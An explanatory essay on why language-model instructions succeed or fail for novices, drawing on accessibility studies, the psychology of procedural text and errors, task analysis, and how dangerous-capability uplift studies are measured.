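# What Makes Model-Generated Instructions Executable by a Novice

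## What it means for instructions to be executable

Instructions are executable when the person using them can carry them out, with the equipment and time available, and get the stated result. Technical writers dealt with this problem long before large language models existed, because customers can struggle to follow a manual that seems clear to the engineer who wrote it. The problem has become more important because these models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will write a procedure (an ordered set of steps for reaching a stated result) for almost any task. The person asking is often a novice, meaning someone with little or no practice in the task, whatever their general education, such as a surgeon laying tiles. Even if an expert approves every line of the model's answer, the surgeon may not be able to tile a floor by following it.

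In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) gave seven blind adults four household products and let them work through the manufacturers' manuals with the AI tools they preferred, such as ChatGPT or Be My AI, an app that describes photographs. One product, a desk organizer, had 15 parts and a manual that relied on diagrams and lines like "Insert panels D into A". Participants wanted the tools to turn this into instructions they could follow by touch. Even when they asked for that outright, about 80% of the answers relied on colours, labels or figure references, and a sighted checker might well have approved those answers.

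Nobody finished the organizer in the 32 minutes allowed. Six of the seven participants got no steps right unaided, under a strict scoring rule that counted every step after an error as wrong. The seventh, a former carpenter, got three of the four steps right. He also assembled a five-part ring light in ten minutes, the only task anyone completed in the study. Participants who knew the AI tools at least as well as he did, but had never done this kind of manual work, struggled with both products. On a lamp timer and an alarm clock, where carpentry doesn't help, he did no better than they did.

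One carpenter is weak evidence, and some of the answers were wrong (ChatGPT mistook a wooden panel for metal mesh). Still, with similar help, the carpenter got most of the way through his task, while six other people didn't get past the start of theirs.

### Correct, understood, performable, achieved

People who call instructions good may mean any of four things. The first is that the text is correct, so someone who followed it exactly would get the result. The second is that the reader understands the text, including which part and which movement each step refers to. The third is that the reader can perform the steps, which may also require a tool, a steady hand or a practised eye. The fourth is that the reader achieves the result, such as an organizer standing on the desk.

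An instruction can be correct, easy to understand, or properly carried out and still not produce the intended result. "Insert panels D into A" is correct, but it doesn't help someone who cannot tell D from two other parts that feel almost the same. Anyone understands "drill a straight hole", but many beginners drill a crooked one. A careful worker can do every step properly and still end up without a usable shelf because a board split.

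Correctness is the easiest of the four to check, so researchers check it most often. For *AssemblyLens* (2026), a system that turns furniture manuals into text for blind and low-vision users, reviewers compared the generated instructions with 34 source manuals. After people corrected the system's earlier lists of parts and connections, 31 of the 34 sets of instructions met the technical criteria. One of the failures left out that the user must tighten the locking nuts from both above and below. Another contained an invented warning against power drills. A count of correct texts gives these two errors equal weight, although the omission could plausibly leave a table wobbling and the invented warning only means some extra work with a hex key.

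A check can approximate a reader's task without testing any readers. In *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (2026), a second model checks whether each page of a generated manual has enough information to work out details such as which part comes next and from which direction it goes in. When the researchers removed the written text, only about 35% of the items passed. When they drew every step from one fixed viewpoint instead of choosing the camera angle for each, the score did not change. A person might still find the fixed viewpoint harder to use, for example when a bracket is half hidden. The researchers say their measure covers what is on the page, not whether a reader would get it right.

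Poor instructions can also lead to good results. *AI Chair 1.0* (2024) is an experienced maker's account of building a chair from scrap wood to ChatGPT's plan. The plan called for screws and glue but didn't specify exactly where they should go. The maker decided where to put them, used twelve screws, and built the chair despite doubts about its thin plywood seat. It creaks but holds the maker's weight. Someone who had never joined two pieces of wood would have had no basis for deciding where to put the screws. Tom's Hardware, a computing site, similarly complained that an early ChatGPT guide to building a PC looked fine at first glance but lacked the details a builder needs to avoid breaking parts.

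### Executable for whom, with what, and in how long

Whether instructions are executable depends on the kind of user, their equipment and their time, as well as the text. The same answer can be executable for a technician but not for a student. Even among novices, some will succeed with almost any text and some with none, so the useful measure is the share of a given kind of user who reach the result under given conditions.

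Time matters because a slow success may count as a failure. Some of the blind participants might have finished the organizer if they had been given an afternoon. Equipment matters because instructions can be right for one machine and wrong for the one the novice is using. Volunteers in the laboratory pilot behind *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had this problem when the model invented details of the equipment in front of them.

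The cleanest evidence about users comes from a browser game in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026). People wrote requests on behalf of a broken-down robot, and each request went to two kinds of helper. "Experts" saw reference information such as the names of the robot's parts, while "novices" did the same task without it. If the request is to join the "Vornak" to the "Torvin", an expert can read the labels on the screen, but a novice needs a description, such as that one part is round and blue. Neither group could ask for clarification. Experts succeeded in 76.2% of trials and novices in 47.9%, even though the writers knew what information their readers might lack. When language models wrote the requests, experts succeeded in 73.9% of trials and novices in 57.5%. The smaller gap is encouraging, but the researchers collected the two sets separately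 and do not claim that models write better requests than people.

The groups in that game differed only in what they could see on the screen. In a workshop they would also differ in skill, much of which is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and usually gained by practice or watching. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) distinguishes expert judgment that could be written down but seldom is, muscle memory that resists being written down at all, and knowledge held in a group's shared practices. Knowing how tight to turn a screw in chipboard is partly the first and partly the second. A model can pass on the unwritten rule if someone has explained it somewhere, but a novice has to learn how a screw feels when it is about to strip by driving screws.

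Practice also makes a task seem to have fewer steps. Hovde (2022), in *Procedural Knowledge and Discourse in Technical Communication*, gives the example of saving a computer file, which a beginner sees as several steps and an experienced user thinks of as one or two. An expert reviewer who reads "save the file" in a model's answer is therefore unlikely to notice that anything is missing.

### From question to result

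When a novice works with a model, the result depends on a chain of events. The novice asks about what matters, the model answers correctly, and the novice understands the answer and acts on it. If the action goes wrong (through a slip of the hand, a forgotten step or a wrong idea of what to do), the novice notices the error and recovers by correcting it before it ruins the result.

The last two links matter most at a critical step, one whose omission or wrong performance makes the whole procedure fail unless someone notices and puts it right. For a single critical step the chain has simple arithmetic. Let *q* be the chance that the novice asks the right question, *c* the chance that the answer is then correct, *u* that the novice understands it, and *a* that the novice performs it properly. The chance of getting the step right first time is

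*p* = *q* × *c* × *u* × *a*

and if the novice notices a failure with chance *n* and repairs a noticed failure with chance *r*, the chance that the step ends well is

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *n* × *r*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the first four chances is 0.9, that the novice notices half of all failures, and that 80% of noticed failures can be repaired. Then *p* is 0.66 and *s* is 0.79. A model that never made a mistake would raise *s* only to 0.84. Raising the chance of noticing a failure from 0.5 to 0.9, with the model's errors unchanged, would raise *s* to 0.90. The formula is too optimistic about failures caused by the model's mistakes, since the novice may have to ask again and may get the same wrong answer. But it shows why making the text more correct need not be the best way to raise *s*.

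*Lost in Instructions* also suggests what a helpful answer might contain besides the steps. When the blind participants gave up on the AI tools and asked the experimenter for help, the experimenter told them how each part felt and where to hold it, then gave a success cue, which is a statement of what the user should see, feel or measure if the step has worked. For the organizer, one cue was that each slot should hold only one smooth panel. Requests for further clarification fell by nearly 80% compared with the repeated prompts to the AI tools. Some of that drop must be due to having a patient person in the room who knew the product and could watch the participant's hands, so the figure does not isolate the value of the cues.

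When a novice fails at a task using a model's instructions, the failure alone doesn't show where the process went wrong. In a 2025 trial described in a post from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 153 novices did laboratory work with or without models, and the models did not significantly improve end-to-end success. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given wrong advice, so poor manual skill did not fully explain the result.

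### Uplift

Evaluators care whether a novice can carry out a model's instructions because they need to judge whether the model puts dangerous skills within reach of untrained people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its risk management, requires strong safeguards once a model gives "novice" actors meaningfully more help towards known biological or chemical threats than the tools of 2021 did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. American and British government institutes also test Anthropic's models before release, according to the company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

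Uplift is the gain in a person's success from having a model, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes a human uplift study as one in which people attempt difficult tasks with and without AI help. The group without AI help is the control arm.

Organisations use the term "uplift" more loosely than this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance from AI, that the British institute reserves the term for harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has applied it to differences between successive model versions. Studies also differ in whom they recruit. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) limit most parts of their study to people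 who have completed at least one college course in a relevant subject but have not finished a degree. Coursework is easy to verify but is a poor measure of practical experience, because someone with a science degree may never have worked at a bench and a hobbyist without one may have spent years there.

There are three common ways to measure uplift for a given group of people and a given alternative to the model. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 20% succeed when they also have a model. The difference in success rates is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points, and the ratio of the rates is 20 / 10 = 2. The odds ratio compares odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 with the model and 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.25 / 0.111 = 2.25.

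A press officer could therefore truthfully report that the model helps one novice in ten, doubles success, or raises the odds of success by 125%. The measures sound different because each compares the change with a different baseline. The difference uses everyone who tried, the ratio uses those who would have succeeded anyway, and the odds ratio uses both successes and failures. Other invented pairs of success rates show how much the measures can differ.

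| Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points | 1.125 | 2.25 |

"Success doubled" can mean ten extra successes among a thousand novices, as in the top row, or four hundred, as in the third. For judging danger, the difference in success rates is usually the first number to ask for because it shows how many more people can do the task, but it should be read alongside the starting rate. Thresholds stated in words don't specify how many novices must be enabled. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy, points out that the biological threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

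*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate" than novices without, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy on these screen-based tasks rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of roughly three and a half and a difference of about 12 points. Treating the odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies makes little difference at rates this low, but in the third row of the table it would turn a doubling into a sixfold gain.

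Ratios also have a ceiling, and an evaluator can set a threshold above it. In the system card for its Claude 4 models (the technical report released with them), Anthropic describes a trial in which small groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and experts scored the plans against a fixed list of criteria. The control arm averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as a 2.53× uplift. It had decided beforehand that 5×, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would mean significant additional risk, and that anything up to 2.8× would be acceptable. But when the control arm scores 25%, a perfect score is only a 4× uplift, and if raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, it cannot exceed 0.75. No model could have reached the threshold for significant risk against this control arm. In the end, Anthropic judged 2.53× too close to rule the risk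 out and added safeguards rather than relying on the threshold.

Those percentages also measure how much of a rubric participants satisfied, not how many participants succeeded. Every participant in the trial, with or without Claude, had at least one critical failure. If one critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, the success rate was zero in both groups, so the difference was zero and the ratio and odds ratio are undefined.

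## How readers turn written steps into actions

To follow a written step, a person has to work out what the words refer to, decide what to do, do it, and judge whether it worked. Psychologists have studied this since the late 1960s, mostly by having people assemble, draw or operate something from short written instructions. Some of the resulting theories explain how readers turn words into actions, and others explain how those actions go wrong.

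Bleeding a radiator can illustrate how readers turn written steps into actions. Air that collects at the top of a hot-water radiator keeps the top cold, and a small valve lets the air out. Once the heating is off and the radiator has cooled, the main step is: "Turn the bleed valve anticlockwise with the key until you hear a hiss, and close it when water appears." Someone who has done this before needs about a minute, but a novice may not know which of the radiator's fittings is the bleed valve.

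### Read a little, do a little

*Factors Affecting the Processing of Procedural Instructions* (Franck Ganier, 2004) describes four activities: reading with understanding, planning, acting, and executive control, which means keeping the goal in mind and checking progress towards it. *L'utilisation des textes procéduraux* (Heurley and Ganier, 2006) goes through the model stage by stage. The reader first forms a goal and holds it in working memory, the small store for current thoughts. A novice usually takes the goal from the title, such as "Bleeding a radiator", while an experienced user already has one, such as getting the bedroom warm by tonight, and looks for the line that helps achieve it.

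The reader then combines the words with what they see on the equipment and what they already know. For the radiator, they must connect "bleed valve" with a small square peg near one top corner and know which way is anticlockwise. If any of this is missing, the reader has to guess and may guess wrong. A novice who mistakes the temperature knob for the bleed valve can follow the rest of the sentence exactly and still not hear the hiss of escaping air.

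Next the reader plans the order of the actions, carries them out, and checks the result against both the step (is there a hiss?) and the goal (has all the air gone?). If either check fails, the reader may reread, try again from memory, or resort to trial and error.

People alternate between reading a little and acting on it. Heurley had students assemble something from instructions that other students had written, and recorded 1,470 bouts of reading. Seventy per cent of the bouts lasted less than ten seconds, and 21 of the 32 readers said they never read instructions right through before starting. Adults with few qualifications, making an apple tart from a recipe, stopped just as regularly to look at the page or the ingredients. When experimenters prevent this by making people read several sentences and then act from memory, performance usually drops sharply. A writer should assume that someone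 carrying out step 4 has not yet read step 5. If a warning about hot water comes after the instruction to open the valve, many readers will open the valve before they see it.

Readers also carry out their own version of a step. In a 1968 experiment that Heurley and Ganier describe, Jones asked people, right after they read a simple instruction, what they were going to do. A quarter of them gave an instruction that differed from the written one. Jones thought they had changed it to suit the action. So even if an expert approves a model's instructions, a novice may follow a slightly different version of them.

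Testing how well readers remember a procedure would not show whether they can follow it. Mills and colleagues had some people read a procedure to recall it and others read it to perform it. Those who read to recall it remembered more of the text, but those who read to perform it did the task much better.

Heurley and Ganier complain that most of these models describe the reader's mental picture in detail but are vague about how it turns into movement. The experiments also use short texts, usually between a sentence and a few pages long, whereas one technician repairing a radar had to look in 41 places across eight documents. A language model could spare a novice much of that searching if the novice can describe the problem well enough to ask about it.

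### Sentences as if-then rules

Kieras and Bovair (1984), in *The Acquisition of Procedures From Text*, tested the idea that readers convert each step into a rule such as "if these conditions hold, then do this". They taught 60 people ten procedures for operating a control panel, with steps such as "Set the ES selector to MA". In their notation, the rule for this step applies if the person is doing the MA procedure and has reached the selector step. The person then sets the selector, waits for the device, drops the selector step as a goal and takes up the next one. The rule therefore specifies the action and also keeps the person's place in the procedure.

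Written this way, the radiator step becomes three rules:

- If the radiator is cool and the valve is shut, turn the key anticlockwise until there is a hiss.
- If the valve is open and air is hissing out, wait.
- If the valve is open and water is coming out, turn the key clockwise until the valve shuts.

Kieras and Bovair used a computer program to compare the rules in each procedure with those a learner already knew. Some were identical to an old rule, some differed from one in a single term, and the rest were new. The number of new rules alone explained 69% of the variation in training time. Each new rule added roughly 60% more time than a rule the learner already knew. People also spent longer on sentences that contained new rules, even on first reading, so they could apparently tell at once which steps were unfamiliar.

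In earlier work with the same device, how long people took to learn a procedure depended on how much of it they already knew, not on how many steps it had. Someone who has bled one radiator has almost nothing to learn from instructions for another, while a novice has to learn all three rules and perhaps what a radiator key is.

The study measured learning time, though, rather than success at a first attempt. Participants heard about each error immediately, reread the instructions, and continued until they got the procedure right three times in a row. A novice working alone on a radiator has nobody to point out errors. The three rules also don't cover what to do if the valve is open and nothing comes out.

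### What each sentence contributes

Farkas (1999), in *The Logical and Rhetorical Construction of Procedural Discourse*, offers a way to find such gaps. He treats a procedure as a description of states and the actions that move the user between them. There are four kinds of state. The desired state is the goal, prerequisite states must hold before the user starts, interim states are milestones on the way, and unwanted states are ones to avoid or escape. Each kind of state tends to appear in a particular kind of sentence.

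| State | Example for the radiator | Where it usually appears | What the reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired | "The radiator will heat evenly from top to bottom." | Title or introduction | A way to tell whether this is the right procedure and whether it worked |
| Prerequisite | "The heating must be off and the radiator cool." | Introduction | A safe starting point |
| Interim | "You will hear air escaping." | Feedback sentence after an action | A way to tell a step that worked from one that failed |
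| Unwanted | "If nothing comes out, close the valve and check the boiler's pressure gauge." | Conditional step, or a warning before the step | A next move when something goes wrong |

Farkas analysed documents rather than testing readers, so the last column contains predictions. The sentence describing an interim state is a success cue, like the ones the experimenter gave the blind participants for the desk organizer.

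How much the text must explain depends on the task. Software gives its own feedback, such as a window opening or a button changing colour, so a help page can use short commands. Farkas argues that tasks without a designed interface, such as tying a knot, need longer explanations and more frequent descriptions of interim states. Those descriptions can be hard to write. In first aid, for example, the body's response to an action is uncertain and difficult to describe in a short sentence. Chatbots often answer in numbered lists of brief commands, which are better suited to explaining a printer menu than how to apply a bandage.

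Farkas also recommends sometimes stating the purpose of a single step. For example, an industrial vacuum cleaner has a label with the instruction to rap on the filter housing "to shake dust from filter to rear cover". He writes that people are often more willing to carry out a step, and often do it better, when they know what it is for. Knowing the purpose may also help when the instructions don't cover a problem. A reader who knows that a valve releases air can recognize that something may be wrong if no air comes out.

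Farkas warns that a long series of conditional sentences about what could go wrong tires readers and keeps pulling them out of the task and into problem-solving. Someone writing a printed page therefore has to choose which failures to mention. A language model can leave the rarer ones until the user asks, but that helps only if the user notices that something has gone wrong.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

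The psychologist James Reason sorted errors by where they arise. *Human Error Types*, a summary of his classification, describes slips and lapses as failures to carry out a correct plan. A slip is an action that goes wrong, usually through a failure of attention or perception, and a lapse is a failure of memory. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan was wrong.

Turning the key clockwise despite knowing that the valve opens anticlockwise is a slip. Leaving to answer the door and forgetting that the valve is open is a lapse. A novice who hears the hiss, takes it for a leak and shuts the valve has made a mistake, even if they handled the key correctly.

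*What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* describes two nurses whose errors show why the distinction matters to anyone writing instructions. One, with more than five years' experience, gave a patient co-codamol instead of codeine. She had seen the word "codeine", but she was busy and the patient had always been on co-codamol before. The other was newly qualified, and nobody had properly explained to her how to spread "when required" doses over 24 hours, so she worked it out herself and got it wrong. A clearer explanation might well have prevented the second error, but it would have done little to prevent the first, because that nurse already knew what the prescription meant.

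### When the text and the situation disagree

Reason's categories fit onto three levels of control that Rasmussen (1983) had described in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, which dealt with people who run industrial plants. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, like signing one's name. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, which they may have learned from experience or taken from someone else, as with a cookbook recipe, Rasmussen's example. When no rule fits, the person moves to knowledge-based behaviour and has to state the goal to themselves, think about how the system works, and devise a plan. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes at the other two.

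A novice following instructions relies largely on someone else's rules. Applying those rules takes automatic skills that the novice may not have, such as feeling when a small valve has closed without forcing it. Even so, following the rules works as long as the situation matches the text.

Suppose the novice opens the valve and nothing comes out. An experienced householder has other rules for this, such as checking the boiler pressure or clearing old paint from the valve's outlet, and can stay at the rule-based level. The novice has only the rules on the page, and none of them fits. Without help, the novice must reason about the heating system, which requires knowing that water pressure pushes the air out, so low pressure or a blocked outlet may be the cause. The instructions can omit this explanation only if everything works as expected.

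Rasmussen describes the same difference in terms of what people perceive. Someone following a rule hears the hiss as a "sign", a cue to wait. It can also be a "symbol" to someone who understands the system, who can reason from it that there is air in the radiator and pressure behind it. If there is no hiss, the rule follower knows only that the expected cue is missing, while the person who understands the system can use the silence to narrow down the fault.

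When the instructions don't match what the novice sees, the novice also has to work out why. They may have turned the wrong fitting, the heating system may have a fault, or the text may be wrong. In the laboratory pilot, the model invented details of the equipment, and a volunteer who had never used that equipment had little basis for thinking the mistake was the model's rather than their own.

Training doesn't remove the problem. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators kept looking for the procedure that covered what was happening. One of them, Faust, later told Congress that they were considering several, and that the one they needed "has not been written, in fact". Another, Frederick, had read a gauge the way the emergency procedure led him to and drew the wrong conclusion. Rasmussen uses the case to show how hard it is to stop looking for a rule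 that isn't there. A novice lacks the years of relevant rules these professionals could draw on, but one with a chatbot can still ask for another rule.

Some mismatches are less obvious. A novice told to close a valve when "water appears" may close it too soon, at the first spurt of water mixed with air. That would be a rule-based mistake, in which a person applies a rule that seems to fit but doesn't. *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis* describes junior doctors making mistakes of this kind when they ordered tests such as an electrocardiogram before checking that the patient's airway was clear.

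Recovering from an error places the same demands on the reader. In *Building on Rasmussen's Work*, a set of lecture slides on Reason's extension of the three levels, Johnson notes that people typically act at the skill-based level before they detect an error and at the rule- or knowledge-based level afterwards. An expert who drops a screw into a cabinet has a rule for getting it out, while a novice has to invent a method. The same slip can therefore set the novice back further, and the chance of repair, *r*, in the previous section's arithmetic depends partly on what the person knows.

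### The forgotten last step

Instructions for bleeding a radiator often end by telling the reader to check the boiler's pressure gauge. Releasing air and water lowers the pressure in a sealed heating system, and the boiler may switch itself off if the pressure falls too far. This step is easy to forget because the valve is already shut and the job feels finished.

Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, use the term "post-completion error" for forgetting a step that remains after the main goal is reached, such as removing a bank card from the machine after taking the cash. They argue that people hold the remaining step in working memory as part of the main goal, so they are likely to forget it once they reach that goal, especially if they have other things to remember. In an acute-care study, junior doctors commonly forgot to remove the tourniquet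 after putting a cannula into a patient's vein.

Byrne and Bovair tested their explanation with a computer game in which players had to switch off a tracking device after destroying an enemy ship. Some players had to remember letters while playing. Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008) report in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* that players with a large working memory and no letters to remember forgot to switch off the device about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for players with a small working memory who had to remember letters.

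Li and colleagues studied interruptions by having participants run a simulated doughnut machine, which they had to clean after each order. Participants forgot to clean the machine 29.8% of the time when an unrelated 75-second task came just before the cleaning step, compared with 8.6% when there was no interruption. An interruption earlier in the procedure made almost no difference. The researchers think each step normally prompts the next, and an interruption breaks that link.

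The researchers excluded two people who did not clean the machine on any trial, because they had probably never learned that they were supposed to. Similarly, a novice who sometimes omits a step has probably forgotten it and needs a reminder, while one who always omits it may not know about it and may need an explanation.

Several experimenters have tried to prevent the error in Byrne and Bovair's game. Chung and Byrne found that a visual cue just before the last step eliminated it, but a cue earlier in the task had no reliable effect. Byrne and Davis tried praise, criticism and retraining, none of which worked better than practice alone. Changing the task so that players had to switch off the tracker before they could finish eliminated the error.

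The players in these experiments had already learned the procedure. A novice following written instructions can read the last step on the page, which should help. But in Ganier's model, a reader who has reached the goal moves on to something else and may never look at the page again.

### Predictions

Together, these theories make predictions that an experiment could contradict:

- Success cues should help readers notice failed steps more than they prevent the failures, raising *n* in the earlier formula more than *p*. A cue that also marks when to stop, like the hiss, should improve the action as well.
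- Describing what a part looks like and where it is should reduce mistakes about which object to use. People who have handled the part before should gain little.
- Conditional steps should reduce knowledge-based mistakes, but only in the situations they cover. This follows a principle that Rasmussen and Vicente, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, propose for control systems, which is to support all three levels without forcing people to a higher one than the task requires. If Farkas is right, adding too many conditions will slow everyone down.
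- Checklists should reduce lapses but do little about misunderstandings. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* recommends them against slips and omissions, and attributes mistakes to causes such as inexperience and poor training.
- Moving a final step to before the goal should work better than a reminder at the top of the page. For the radiator, the reader could check the pressure gauge before switching the heating back on, because a warm radiator is what they wanted in the first place.

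Wording cannot prevent some errors. Instructions can warn that a badly fitting key will round off the valve's square peg, but they cannot give the reader the manual skill that comes with practice, and they do little to change the habits that led the experienced nurse to the wrong drug. A fixed text also cannot cover a situation that its writer did not foresee. A language model can respond to such a situation, but only after the novice has noticed and described it.

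The theories also don't predict the size of any of these effects. The same explanation of post-completion errors is compatible with a rate of 15% or 75%. *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* describes a computer simulation that reproduced the sizes of several such effects, including a 30% effect of interruptions, but other researchers had already measured them. Rasmussen warned in 1983 that the pressing need for predictions had led engineers to quantify human performance too early, and he considered knowledge-based behaviour the hardest kind to model. Theory gives a reason to add "you will hear air escaping" to the radiator instructions, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the sentence would help one novice in three or one in fifty.

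## Task analysis and the steps that experts leave out

A procedure that gave an explanation, cue and fallback for every hand movement would be too long to be useful, so a writer has to decide which steps need them. Task analysis, the systematic breakdown of a task into goals, actions, decisions and the knowledge each needs, offers a way to decide. It is limited because analysts get most of their information from experts, who leave out a great deal when they describe what they do.

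### Goals, operations and plans

Annett, Duncan and other British psychologists developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s to train people who ran steel and petrochemical plants. Older time-and-motion methods listed a worker's movements, which suited repetitive jobs. But in a complex job, the same goal may need different actions on different days, as Annett (2003) points out in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*. So the analyst starts from the goal, divides it into sub-goals, and divides those again where necessary. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, counts error prediction and the design of job aids among the method's later uses.

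Each piece of the breakdown, called an "operation", has a goal, an input (the circumstances that call for it), an action, and feedback that shows whether the person has reached the goal. To hammer in a nail, for example, you check whether it is flush, hit it if it isn't, and check again. Annett thinks people often underestimate problems with feedback, partly because they describe tasks as "do x" rather than "achieve state x". An analyst who must fill in the feedback for every operation will soon find the steps that lack a success cue.

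A "plan" is the rule for the order of the operations. When someone replaces the washer in a dripping kitchen tap, the rubber disc that seals off the water, most of the plan is a fixed sequence. One part is a choice, because you close the main stopcock for the house only if the tap still runs after you close the valve under the sink. In another part, you have to hold the tap still with one hand while you turn the spanner with the other. A numbered list handles the sequence well, but a line such as "unscrew the top of the tap" doesn't show that the job needs both hands.

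### When to stop splitting

An analyst could keep dividing operations until the instructions covered how to grip a screwdriver. In 1967 Annett and Duncan proposed that analysts stop dividing an operation once the probability of failure, *p*, multiplied by the cost of failure, *c*, is acceptably low. Analysts often have to estimate both numbers.

The following example applies the rule to the tap, with invented figures, for someone who has changed many washers and for a novice. In this example, any expected loss above £1 is too high.

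| Step | Cost of failure | Expert: chance of failure | Expert: *p* × *c* | Novice: chance of failure | Novice: *p* × *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the water | £300 (flooded floor) | 0.2% | £0.60 | 10% | £30.00 |
| Take the tap apart | £20 (lost screw, scratched tap) | 2% | £0.40 | 20% | £4.00 |
| Swap the washer | £5 (wrong size, trip to the shop) | 4% | £0.20 | 10% | £0.50 |
| Put the tap back together | £40 (damaged thread) | 1% | £0.40 | 10% | £4.00 |
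| Turn the water on and check for leaks | £50 (slow leak into the cupboard) | 1% | £0.50 | 10% | £5.00 |

For the expert, the losses for the whole job add up to £2.10, so the analyst splits it once, into these five steps, and stops. The text can be a single line: "Isolate the supply, dismantle the tap, change the washer, reassemble, test." For the novice, every step except swapping the washer needs splitting again. The first might become:

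- Under the sink, find the small valve on the pipe that leads to the dripping tap.
- Turn the slot in the valve with a screwdriver until it lies across the pipe.
- Open the tap. The water should slow to a drip and then stop.
- If it keeps running, don't take anything apart. Close the main stopcock and try the tap again.

Suppose the description of the valve cuts the novice's failures from 10% to 3%, and opening the tap as a check reveals nine in ten of the remaining failures. The expected loss is then 0.03 × 0.1 × £300 = £0.90, and the analyst can stop. The expected loss would be £9 with the description alone and £3 with the check alone.

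An experienced plumber would find most of those lines tedious, but a novice given the one-line version might not get past "isolate the supply". Annett makes the same point about verbs such as "chamfer" and "marinate", which are complete instructions for some people but need to be broken into steps for others. He adds that people often overlook how much performance depends on the operator as well as the equipment, and that an analysis for training complete novices may therefore need much more detail.

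The result in this example depends mostly on the novice's *p*, which an analyst often gets from someone who hasn't been a novice for twenty years. If a plumber guesses that only 0.3% of beginners would fail to turn off the water, the product is £0.90 and the analyst stops at "turn off the water" without breaking it into smaller steps.

### What surgeons leave out

People find it hard to describe skills that have become automatic. Annett recalls a plant where skilled operators were unsure how they reached an important decision. Experimenters blocked one source of information after another and found that an operator was unknowingly listening to the machinery rather than looking at the product. Instructions based on an interview with that operator would have told the novice to watch the wrong thing.

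Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for drawing out the decisions and cues that experts leave out. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists observation, thinking aloud, interviews with probing questions, and reviews of critical incidents. For *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers showed nine experts video clips of bypass operations and asked what they were thinking. The interviews produced 137 items, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls.

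Researchers can also use the method to measure what experts omit. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors who watched. All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and they had to think aloud and be as thorough as they could. An analyst then reviewed the films with them, asked about each decision, and used their answers to write a checklist of 26 steps and a list of decisions (the paper gives both 14 and 16 as the total). One decision was how hard you can push without causing harm.

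In a later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. The study's list of 46 steps drew on interviews with three other surgeons. For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, by Clark and colleagues, ten trauma surgeons described an emergency shunt procedure. Four described it from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one was interviewed using cognitive task analysis.

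| Procedure | Experts | Actions not mentioned | Actions without "how to do it" | Decisions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 3, teaching | 39–54% | 50–74% | 57–75% |
| Cricothyrotomy | 3, teaching | 51% | 87% | 73% |
| Emergency shunt | Surgeons describing it unaided | – | – | nearly 70% |

The samples are tiny, and the three studies come from overlapping groups of researchers. In the colonoscopy study, the checklist came from the same three surgeons and a single analyst, and Sullivan and colleagues found no agreed list of steps to compare it with. The juniors were watching, so a surgeon may have left some of the "how" to the demonstration. Someone writing for a reader who can't see the operation might say more. But the surgeons knew they were supposed to be thorough, and the pattern was the same wherever the researchers measured it. The experts mentioned many of the actions,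 seldom explained how to do them, and left out most of the decisions.

Probing experts recovers some of the steps they leave out, but not all. In the cricothyrotomy study, the surgeons described an average of 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after prompting. The average interview still missed about a third of the procedure, which is a good reason to combine several experts. The work is slow: Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis took about 30 hours, and the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends three to six months, typically with more than 15 experts.

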